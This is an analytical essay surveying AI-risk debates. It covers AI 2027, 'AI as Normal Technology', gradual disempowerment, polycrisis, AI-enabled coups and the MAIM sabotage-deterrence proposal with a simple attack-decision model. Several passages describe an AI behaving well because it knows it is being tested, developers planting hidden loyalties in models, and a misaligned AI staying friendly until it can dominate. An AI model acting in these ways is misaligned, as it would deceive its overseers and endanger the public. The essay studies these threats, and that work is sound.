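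Controlling the large data centres would also no longer be enough if researchers found a way to build superintelligence with far fewer chips. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one commenter wanted to restrict the publication of new methods for this reason. Kokotajlo replied that Plan A already tries to slow such discoveries and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He added that an indefinite halt, called Plan S, might even be better than Plan A.

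### What one detailed story is good for

Adding details to a scenario makes it less likely to come true, but people often find it more believable. If a scenario needs eight independent things to happen and each has an 80% chance, the scenario has a 17% chance. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. The average answer was 0.14%. Another group, asked about both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations, gave 0.47%, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone.

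Someone who finds *AI 2027* gripping should therefore trust it a little less. But the scenario's low probability doesn't measure the risk from AI, because many other paths could lead to the same outcome. Demski used this point against Buterin, arguing that if one biological attack would fail, a superintelligence would probably choose something better. That reply is reasonable once, but if a scenario's proponents give it every time, no evidence about defences can count against their view. *AI 2027* acknowledges this problem, saying that much of the project's value would have been lost if it had merely asserted that a clever enough AI finds a way to win.

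AI 2027 is specific enough that Buterin could make his best objection by comparing its cures of 2029 with its undefended cities of 2030. Readers can challenge the Oversight Committee, the two-month lead and the refused Chinese offer in the same way, by asking what would happen if any of them changed. The authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing and explored many other branches, most of which readers never see.

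One remedy is to publish several stories. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels has written five, which differ in how fast AI progresses and how few developers control it. In one of them, progress plateaus. A politician who reads all five is less likely to conclude that a race with China is inevitable. But most politicians will read one at most, and *AI 2027* reached the vice president partly because it was a single story with characters, dates and an ending.

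## Slow change: whether institutions adapt or lose their hold

In *AI 2027*, the public has about three months to act after it first hears of the dangerous AI. Two other 2025 works describe changes that could take years or decades, and they disagree about whether the extra time would help. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect institutions to adapt to AI much as they adapted to electricity. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people largely because they need people, and that AI could remove that need.

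### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the progress of a technology into four stages and think that each has its own speed limit.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as the language models behind chatbots | The cost of computing, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Unreliable results, slow trials in the real world, and know-how that nobody has written down |
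| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | The time it takes to learn it and change habits |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through the economy | Reorganising firms and changing laws and professional norms |

AlphaZero, a game-playing program, took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. That loop took over two decades, because developers could not safely let thousands of cars learn on the road while they still drove badly. Electricity spread slowly for a different reason. Factory owners gained much from it only when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people, so it hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his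 first central power station.

Hospitals have good reason to be cautious about AI. The software company Epic sold them a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use to a doctor who has not yet noticed the problem.

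These delays matter because Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI does good or harm when people use it, rather than when a laboratory develops it. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that the long path from capability to impact gives society "many points of leverage", so people can worry less about how fast capabilities grow. They claim that people will have time to find and fix problems, not that AI will be harmless, so their optimism depends heavily on how institutions react.

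Some good examples support the view that institutions adapt. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading. Regulators responded with new rules that halt trading when prices move too far. Steamboat operators and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. The self-driving company Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

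Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample to their own argument. The companies competed to make their feeds more absorbing, and regulators were slow to act. Researchers still disagree about what the feeds do to people, whereas a car crash usually has an identifiable cause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to be like cars and others to be like social media. They also admit that regulators could be too late if people adopted AI very quickly in areas where mistakes are dangerous.

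### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They deny that this leads to a superintelligence that humans can't control, because they think power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the whole planet because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so the Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares AI with people who use AI, rather than with people working without it.

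For AI to cause a catastrophe in this way, a capable system must first gain a great deal of power and then use it against human interests. Many alignment researchers assume that the first step will happen and try to give the AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first step by limiting what any AI is able to do. Their methods mostly come from ordinary engineering:

- Auditors test a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
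- Each system gets access only to the files and tools it needs for its task.
- Automatic cut-offs stop it when it crosses a safety limit.
- Designers make its actions reversible where they can.
- Simpler, more reliable AIs watch the more capable ones.

They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would soon be approving everything without looking, or a less careful competitor would win. But they expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

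They also argue that an AI has to earn trust in small tasks before anyone gives it large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off long before it ran a factory. This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that takes orders too literally, but a weaker one to the fear of an AI that behaves well because it knows people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine an AI's internals and use AI to help detect it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, those tools fail, so the disagreement is partly about how well they will work on much more capable systems. Their essay also leaves out military AI, where secrecy and the fear of losing a war could weaken the normal incentives to be careful.

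### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on releasing models for anyone to download. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become ever more intrusive. Restrictions would also leave everyone dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. A similar dependence on Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread easily in the 2000s.

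They would put the main defences at the point where an attack reaches its target. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, but a mail filter can look for suspicious patterns and a browser can block a fake website. Buterin similarly prefers to strengthen the defences of potential victims.

They acknowledge that widely available models and many competing developers would help if AI is normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Restricting AI to a few closely watched companies would have the opposite effects. They therefore start with measures that help in both cases, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory reporting of incidents and more technical experts in government. They also recommend cautiously promoting open models and being ready to change course. That works only if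 governments get the evidence in time to act on it, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### The argument with *AI 2027* and later critics

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say it is surprisingly hard to find a middle position between their view and that of *AI 2027*, because the two views differ on how technology affects society. If they are wrong, they say, they are likely to be entirely wrong rather than slightly wrong. The biggest disagreement is over AI that improves itself. This drives the whole story in *AI 2027*, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles are outside the AI, in laws, organisations and slow experiments, so a better design would not remove them. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved.

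They also cite Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years up to 2026, which was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he later acknowledged. This supports their claim that technical progress is easier to predict than what people do with it. It also makes their own optimism about society harder to justify, since they are predicting the part that people usually get wrong. When Kokotajlo's side asks them to describe 2035 or 2045, they decline, saying that such scenarios only make sense in the other worldview.

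Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he was still treating human ability as biological, whereas they meant people with training, data and tools.

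A critic writing in 2026 thought both predictions were already failing. The Forecasting Research Institute had found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public but were about 20% behind the best human forecasters, and it projected from the trend that they would catch up by mid-2027. That would be strong evidence against the prediction about forecasting, though a fair test needs to compare the models with a team of good forecasters who have tools. On persuasion, the critic cited an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, usually argued more persuasively than people did. But people risk nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the experiment is a weak test of whether AI can make them act against their interests.

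The same critic used chess to argue against the idea that people with AI will stay ahead of AI alone. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of humans and computers, and for years such teams beat the best programs. By about 2013 the human no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor say chess is unusual because it rewards fast calculation. The critic answered that AI also overtook people at predicting the shapes of proteins, which doesn't depend on speed in that way.

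### A quarter of American businesses

American adoption figures for 2026 mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in some part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% from December to early May. TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter, close to what businesses had expected six months earlier. By December the figure was about a quarter, Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a rise of about seven percentage points in a year. At that pace, half of American businesses would be using AI by mid-2030.

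Older figures are not directly comparable. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, but it now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used a chatbot only for advertising could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Adoption was also growing quickly under the old wording. Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that it rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

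Counting firms also makes AI look rarer than it is, because a three-person bakery counts as much as a bank. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the working paper's figure from 18% to 32%, and Allen reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. But people who use AI may use it very little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

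AI's capabilities grew much faster than its use. By 2026 AI was writing about 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, and an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this combination of rapid technical progress and slow economic change.

However, average adoption matters much less for a catastrophe than for the economy. The critic of 2026 argued that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. An AI company can use its newest model for research the day it finishes training, and a criminal gang can use a model without the reorganisation a factory would need. When Anthropic restricted its bug-finding model Mythos Preview in April, about four in five American businesses were not using AI at all, but their computers were still vulnerable to anyone who had such a model. Slow adoption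 gives institutions time to deal with lost jobs, but not necessarily with a dangerous model that only a few people have.

### When institutions no longer need people

In a January 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues also describe gradual change. In their scenario, people lose control because each company, government and household has reasons to replace human work and judgement with something cheaper and better. This can happen without an AI rebellion or a secret plan, even if the individual systems do what their owners ask.

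They distinguish two ways people keep large institutions on their side. One is deliberate, through voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so even a ruler who cares nothing for the population has to keep it reasonably healthy and cooperative. It is hard to know how much this dependence protects people, because no society has ever been without it.

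In the economy, companies that replace workers with AI beat those that don't. As wages disappear, the reason to invest in people disappears too. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, expects investors to stop funding things like universities once machines give a better return. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read, watch and talk to. Movements that ruined their followers tended to die out in the past because they needed living people to spread them, but an idea spread by AI systems could survive even if it ruined everyone who believed it. In government, AI takes over administration and policing, and AI companies pay most of the taxes, so officials have less to fear from an unhappy public.

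Each change makes the others harder to resist. Workers losing their wages may ask the government for protection, but AI companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and winning over the public. A government can use AI to watch and persuade its citizens, which can make it harder for them to organise. If people see handing decisions to AI as sensible and modern, a politician who resists seems old-fashioned. By the time most people want the government to intervene, it may have lost both its reason to do so and its power over the companies.

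This process has hardly begun in the labour market. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reported that companies had blamed AI for about 208,000 layoffs since May 2023, and that Goldman Sachs found the effects limited to a few industries and groups of workers. In November, Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reported that building data centres had created 319,000 construction jobs, and that Goldman thought the layoff wave was only delayed. Employers still need people, so we can't infer from these figures how institutions would behave if employers no longer did.

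### A government that lives on AI profits

In 2024 the US federal government got more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, and about a tenth from taxes on company profits. Suppose a government collects 80 of every 100 dollars from people's earnings and 20 from AI companies. The companies ask for a law that gives them cheap land and electricity at the public's expense. The law would raise the companies' tax payments by 10% and reduce people's earnings, and the tax they pay on them, by 10%. The government would gain 2 dollars and lose 8, so the finance minister has a good reason to oppose the law.

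After years of automation, 20 dollars come from earnings and 80 from AI companies. The same law would now bring in 8 dollars and cost 2.

People also have less bargaining power with the second government. A general strike that stopped all earnings for a month would cost the first government about 6.70 dollars of its yearly 100, but the second only about 1.70. If three companies of equal size pay the 80 dollars, any one of them can threaten to take nearly 27 dollars abroad.

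The arithmetic omits the fact that voters could still remove the minister. Countries that depend on oil income are the closest real comparison. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive a large income that doesn't depend on citizens' work. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and army and to do most of the work in its economy, while the second government in the example may not need its citizens for these things.

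### Property, votes and protest

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that people who lose their wages may still own capital. If AIs earn no wages, he argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn money, governments can tax it at more than 50% and give the revenue to people. Davidson expects great inequality, because few people own much capital, but he doesn't see why humans as a whole would lose control.

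Kulveit replied that both solutions make people more dependent on the state, because property is worth having only while the state protects it, and somebody has to collect the tax and pass it on. Another defender of the paper pointed out that a worker robbed of their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

A simple calculation shows that a tax on AIs' returns could keep their wealth from overtaking people's. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and it grows by 5% a year, while AIs that answer to nobody control the other 1%, which grows by 10%. The AIs' wealth would overtake people's after about 99 years, or about 21 years if an AI boom raised the two rates to 20% and 50%. In the slower case, taxing half the AIs' returns would equalise the growth rates and hold their share at 1%. One commenter saw no reason why the rates should differ, since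 people could have AI advisers too. That would be a strong answer if the advisers really served their clients.

Culture is harder to protect with money. Davidson argues that if people remain rich, they will decide what sells, and that those who choose well will visibly flourish, so others will copy them. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want. He cites anonymous political accounts run from India and Pakistan, which he thinks influence Elon Musk. Musk is more than ten million times as rich as the people who run them.

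Davidson's most important objection is that people could respond to these problems as they emerge. A coup or an AI takeover might become obvious only when it was too late, but gradual disempowerment would give people years to study it with AI's help. Another commenter asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that voters were starving while the country built golden statues to AI. The public backlash of 2026 suggests that many people will object long before things get that bad.

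Strikes and sabotage, which Jedlička finds missing from accounts of gradual disempowerment, might also interrupt the process, but workers would have less power to do so as AI replaced more of them. A crude guide to the strength of this resistance is the share of workers who have lost their jobs multiplied by the share of the economy that still needs workers. The result is 0.09 when AI has replaced a tenth of workers, rises to 0.25 at half, and falls back to 0.09 at nine-tenths. Few people are angry at the start, and by the end they have little labour left to withhold. Votes keep their force for longer, as long as elections stay fair and someone carries out the results.

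Kulveit doubts that formal power is enough to keep real control. Britain still collects its taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. A reader objected that kings did not lose their power by accident. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way peacefully with such examples in mind. On this reading, people would notice when AI took the decisive powers from them, but they might still fail to stop it, as Charles did.

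Davidson can't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AI advisers, since so few of them would need to coordinate. He thinks everyone could lose power even if AI does what its developers intend, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that a leader might knowingly agree to let an AI take over in a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then. Rivals would then feel pressure to accept similar bargains to keep up.

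The difference would be small for most people. If a few dozen owners and officials kept control and everyone else lost it, elections, strikes and courts would still have failed as checks on power.

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies selling products that flatter their users and play down long-term dangers. Some people still want honest AI and can buy it, but they tend to use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Everyone else dismisses their warnings as snobbery. The evidence of danger is public, but the response fails because most people have bought AI that helps them ignore it.

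### Too many problems at once

Institutions might also fail because they are overworked. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Bales, assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow with AI's help, and that no AI tries to seize unlimited resources. These are close to the conditions in which Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to cope. Bales argues that catastrophe is still plausible if cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons, accidents and unemployment make one another worse.

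He identifies four ways in which such harms could reduce a society's ability to respond:

- Unemployment and inequality create unrest and even coup attempts, which weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and attention, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
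- Disinformation and rapid change make it harder to agree on what is wrong.

Suppose a government can deal with ten serious AI incidents a month and nine occur, so it keeps up. If exhaustion and budget cuts reduce its capacity to eight, it falls behind by one incident a month and has twelve unresolved after a year, even though AI is causing no more incidents than before. If the unresolved incidents reduce its capacity further, the backlog grows faster.

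Bales thinks the final result could be extreme concentration of power, a world where competing AI systems make the important decisions, or an outright AI takeover. He doesn't try to show that any of this is likely. He compares his work to the way NASA studies how a mission might fail, and he deliberately concentrates on cases where the harms outweigh the benefits. He says in a footnote that a dramatic AI accident might instead lead to careful regulation and so reduce other harms. A forecast should give that possibility more attention, because institutions often improve after a failure. Whether they would here depends on how much time they have between emergencies.

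### Coups without accomplices

Every ruler has needed other people's help, and those people have sometimes refused. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Some of the soldiers held back, enough legislators got inside to vote against martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, argues that advanced AI could make such refusals impossible. If a coup needs 50 officers and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, there is a 92% chance that at least one refuses. But fifty copies of the same AI would probably all refuse or all obey. A perfectly obedient AI could be ideal for carrying out a coup, so the danger doesn't depend on the AI being misaligned.

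Forethought, a research group, describes three routes to a coup. In the first, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. This might happen without an obvious plot if, for example, an army rushing to match a rival trains its robots to follow both the law and the president without deciding which comes first. In the second, the head of an AI company secretly makes its systems loyal to himself, and those systems pass the loyalty on to the models they help build, including ones the army later buys. In the third, a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into the army's machines. They might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest did not intervene.

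All this requires AI far beyond the systems of 2025, and the first two routes also require governments or armies to rely on it. Slow adoption would therefore delay those two routes, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But their argument leaves out armies, and an army that fears losing a war has more reason to adopt AI quickly than a hospital or a bank does.

Forethought recommends that independent experts examine AI models for hidden loyalties, that armies buy AI from several suppliers, and that no one person be able to command enough military AI to seize power. It also advises governments not to merge AI development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with much of this, since they also fear dependence on a few systems. A determined president could remove many of these safeguards before attempting a coup. Forethought still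 thinks powerful people have good reason to support the safeguards now, while nobody can be sure who would control the AI systems.

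## Deterrence between states: the MAIM proposal

A president or chief executive who used AI to take control of one country would still have other countries to deal with. According to balance-of-power theory, states join forces against any state that comes close to dominating the rest, because each would rather have several powerful neighbours than be ruled by one. European coalitions fought Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler partly for this reason. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang predict that states would respond similarly to AI, but would sabotage a rival's project before it gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

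### Balancing and the alternatives

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) uses a strict definition of balancing, under which a state is balancing only if it is trying to stop another from dominating the whole system of states. It can do this by forming alliances or by building up its own strength, often by copying the leader's technology and methods. A threatened state may instead join the stronger side in return for milder treatment or a share of the gains, which political scientists call bandwagoning. Or it may free-ride by doing nothing and hoping that other states will resist, which is called buck-passing.

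Suppose five states will each lose 100 if a sixth dominates them. Each state that resists loses 30 by doing so and lowers the chance of domination by 20 percentage points. If all five resist, each loses 30 instead of 100. But resisting lowers a state's own expected loss from domination by only 20, so each state does better by staying out, whatever the others do. If all five reason this way, none resists and the sixth state dominates them.

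Free-riding is easiest when many states could resist. If the United States came close to dominating the world with AI, France or Japan could leave resistance to other states, but China could hardly do so.

### Eight cases outside modern Europe

The American theorist Kenneth Waltz held that dominance has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate", but most of the evidence came from modern Europe. William Wohlforth and eight colleagues tested the claim with eight case studies from other times and places in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007). These are some of the systems they studied:

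| System | Strongest state | How the others responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle East, 900–600 BCE | Assyria | Coalitions stopped it for a time but broke up. Babylonians and Medes took its capital in 612 BCE, after it had dominated the region for over a century |
| Greece, fifth century BCE | Persia | A few dozen of many hundred city-states fought the invasion of 480 BCE, and won. Thebes sided with Persia |
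| Mediterranean, about 200 BCE | Rome | Smaller Greek states asked Rome for help against two nearby kingdoms. Rome defeated both and came to dominate them all |
| India, 600–232 BCE | Magadha | It absorbed its neighbours over several generations, and its kings eventually ruled most of the subcontinent |
| China, to 221 BCE | Qin | It conquered six rivals in about ten years. The last of them, Qi, had stood by while Qin destroyed the others |
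| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China | Korea and Vietnam mostly accepted Chinese leadership and paid tribute |

Kaufman and colleagues, whose book accompanies the article, say that in their cases the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Wohlforth and his colleagues argue that one clear counterexample would refute a universal law, and that eight "demolish it". Balancing failed for several reasons. Qi free-rode on other states' efforts. The smaller Greek states balanced against neighbouring kingdoms, which helped a more distant power that turned out to be more dangerous. A government that feared both American and Chinese AI could make the same mistake.

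Domination was most likely when the rising state could govern what it conquered, so that each conquest made it stronger, and when no new great power arrived from outside the system. Both conditions could hold for AI. A state with enough obedient AI would have plenty of administrators for the places it took over, and no great powers remain outside the current system. However, China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so they could destroy a stronger enemy's cities even while losing a war, which no ancient state could do.

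The eight cases do not show how often balancing fails. The researchers wanted to refute a universal law, which takes only counterexamples, so they did not need a representative sample. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four recent books on the subject, including the one by Kaufman and colleagues, and concluded that they provide strong evidence against the idea that a balance is the normal condition of international politics. He distinguished whether states try to balance from whether a balance results, since they may try and fail.

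A more recent puzzle for the theory is why the other great powers formed no military alliance against the United States after the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left it far stronger than any other country. Jack Levy and William Thompson offered an explanation in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010). Over five centuries, European states often united against the strongest army on the continent but much less often against the leading sea power, which was more interested in markets than in its neighbours' land. Stephen Walt has long argued that states balance against threats rather than against power as such, and in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026) he writes that nobody should be surprised at how the world is reacting to President Trump's threats.

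If Walt is right, a country that leads in AI might meet little resistance while it sells useful services, and much more once it starts making threats. A misaligned AI, or a government that planned to dominate, would therefore have good reason to stay friendly until it no longer needed to.

### How MAIM would work

MAIM mainly concerns the United States and China, each of which would deter the other. Hendrycks and colleagues think each has two reasons to fear the other's project. The rival could use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of the AI, which could then harm everyone. A state that trusted its rival's intentions would therefore still have a reason to stop the project.

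The rival could respond with increasingly drastic measures:

1. It spies on the project to find out how far it has got.
2. It sabotages the project secretly, so that the work goes badly and nobody knows why.
3. It attacks the project's computers openly.
4. It attacks the data centres physically, as a last resort.
5. It threatens other targets or widens the conflict.

The hope is that a government that expects this will not try to build a superintelligence alone, so nobody will have to carry out the threat. Both countries would go on using AI in their economies and armed forces. The strategy also includes efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

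The name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAD, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack that has already killed millions of its people, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike first, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The country would have to persuade its own citizens and allies that the danger was real, using intelligence it might not want to publish.

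MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a proposal. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, repeats the prediction that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. It proposes measures to turn the impulse to sabotage such a rival into stable deterrence. For that to work, each side must be able to see the other's dangerous projects, both must know roughly which projects would provoke an attack, and an attack must do lasting damage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree on the steps of escalation in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and let the other side inspect them.

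History gives MAIM's prediction only mixed support. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and raised the idea of joint action with the Soviet Union, but President Johnson decided against it. However, a superintelligence might let China dominate the United States, which a Chinese bomb would not have done.

### When a rival would attack

A government that is considering sabotage has to compare what it would prevent with what it would risk. In a simple model, it attacks if

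f · p · D > s + r · W

Here *p* is the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will come to dominate it, *D* is what the rival would then lose, and *f* is the chance that sabotage would prevent the leader's dominance. The direct cost of the attack is *s*, the risk that it starts a war is *r*, and *W* is what the rival would lose in that war.

If *f* is 0.5, *D* is 100, *s* is 2, *r* is 0.1 and *W* is 100, the risks and costs of attacking total 12. A rival then attacks if it puts the leader's chance of dominance above 24%. At 30%, it expects an attack to prevent a loss of 15, so it attacks. At 20%, it expects to prevent a loss of only 10, so it doesn't.

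A leader that knows this has an incentive to hide its progress. If its real chance of dominance is 60% but the rival believes it is 20%, the rival doesn't attack, and the leader, expecting no attack, has no reason to stop. But secrecy can also provoke an attack, because a rival that can't see inside a project may assume the worst and attack one that would never have led to dominance.

The leader could also protect its data centres better as it advances. Suppose that *p* is 20% and *f* is 0.5 this year, and that *p* will be 50% and *f* 0.2 next year. In either year, the rival would expect an attack to prevent a loss of 10 but cost 12. If it considers each year separately, it never attacks, although the danger more than doubles. If it foresees the change, it should use next year's 50% in this year's calculation. It would then expect an attack now to prevent a loss of 25, so it would attack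 at once. Better defences may therefore bring an attack forward, while the project is still easy to damage.

These figures also assume that a war would be no worse than domination by the other side. If the war would be ten times as bad, the expected loss from attacking rises to 102. Sabotage that works half the time prevents an expected loss of at most 50, so the rival would not attack even if it were otherwise certain to be dominated. A country's nuclear weapons may therefore deter attacks on its data centres as well as invasion.

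### Objections and replies

Most of the criticism concerns quantities in this calculation that the rival would have to estimate. Deterrence depends on countries observing one another's progress, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that doing this reliably is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power supply, but not what the computers are doing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American observers with a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported training cost. Someone who had only counted chips would probably have underestimated the company's progress.

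The two sides also need to know how much progress is too much. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* discusses an earlier proposal for a treaty whose members would be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. That scheme depends on there being a level of progress that other countries can detect in time to stop the work before it produces smarter-than-human AI. MAIM also needs such a level, but has no treaty to define it. A natural choice is the point at which AI takes over AI research from people. But companies may hand over this work one task at a time, in which case no single step would seem to justify a war.

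Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is sceptical of the whole plan. One reason for doubt is that sabotage may only delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret nuclear weapons programme. An AI developer that kept copies of its model and research elsewhere could also start again, although replacing tens of thousands of chips would take time.

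In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI development for a while, but not to stop it permanently. Better algorithms and chips reduce the computing power that a project needs, and researchers are learning to train one AI across several sites. If a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips today and that number halves every year, it will need about 3,000 in five years, few enough to fit in an ordinary-looking building. Plan A's licensing of chips would have the same difficulty.

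The attacker's options may also narrow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important AI projects to become much better protected, partly because AI will find and fix weaknesses in their software. If spies and hackers can no longer get in, missiles are the only threat left. The leading state might not believe that its rival would fire them, and the rival might do so anyway. The rival might also hit the wrong target, such as a data centre that it mistakenly believes is training the most advanced model.

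Both governments also have to believe in MAIM for it to work. A leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may not understand why an ordinary-looking project alarms the other side. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, President Kennedy remarked that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply his remark to AI. A shared understanding is harder to maintain for AI than for nuclear weapons because the technology keeps changing, so an understanding two governments reach about one year's models may not cover the next year's.

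Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to some of these objections. If superpowers would threaten sabotage anyway, its dangers are no reason to reject MAIM, and inspections and agreed limits could only make the situation safer. This answer is weaker if publicising MAIM makes governments more likely to consider attacks they would otherwise have ruled out. It also doesn't answer the objection that an attack would fail.

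Inspections would address the observability problem by replacing guesses about *p* with evidence. But two governments that trust each other enough to allow inspections have already made much of the progress needed for a treaty. The threat of sabotage might then be most useful as a reason to negotiate one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't tell whether deterrence or a race is more dangerous. They think deterrence would deserve most consideration if there were good evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance was imminent. A mistaken attack is also most likely then, because the attacker has the least time to check the evidence.

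### Would a lead in AI win a war?

MAIM's threats make sense only if the rival thinks a lead in AI would let the leader dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that it would. Dominance may depend on how far ahead an AI is, not on reaching some fixed level, as people often imagine. An AI at level 30 might overpower opponents at level 15 but not those at level 29. The leader would then need a very large lead, and rivals could reduce it by copying or stealing the leader's models.

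Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on the military effects of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which suggests that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. In this view, military strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics has been too slow for AI to manufacture them quickly. A state that used its lead in AI to design a perfect drone might therefore still have fewer drones than its enemy many months later.

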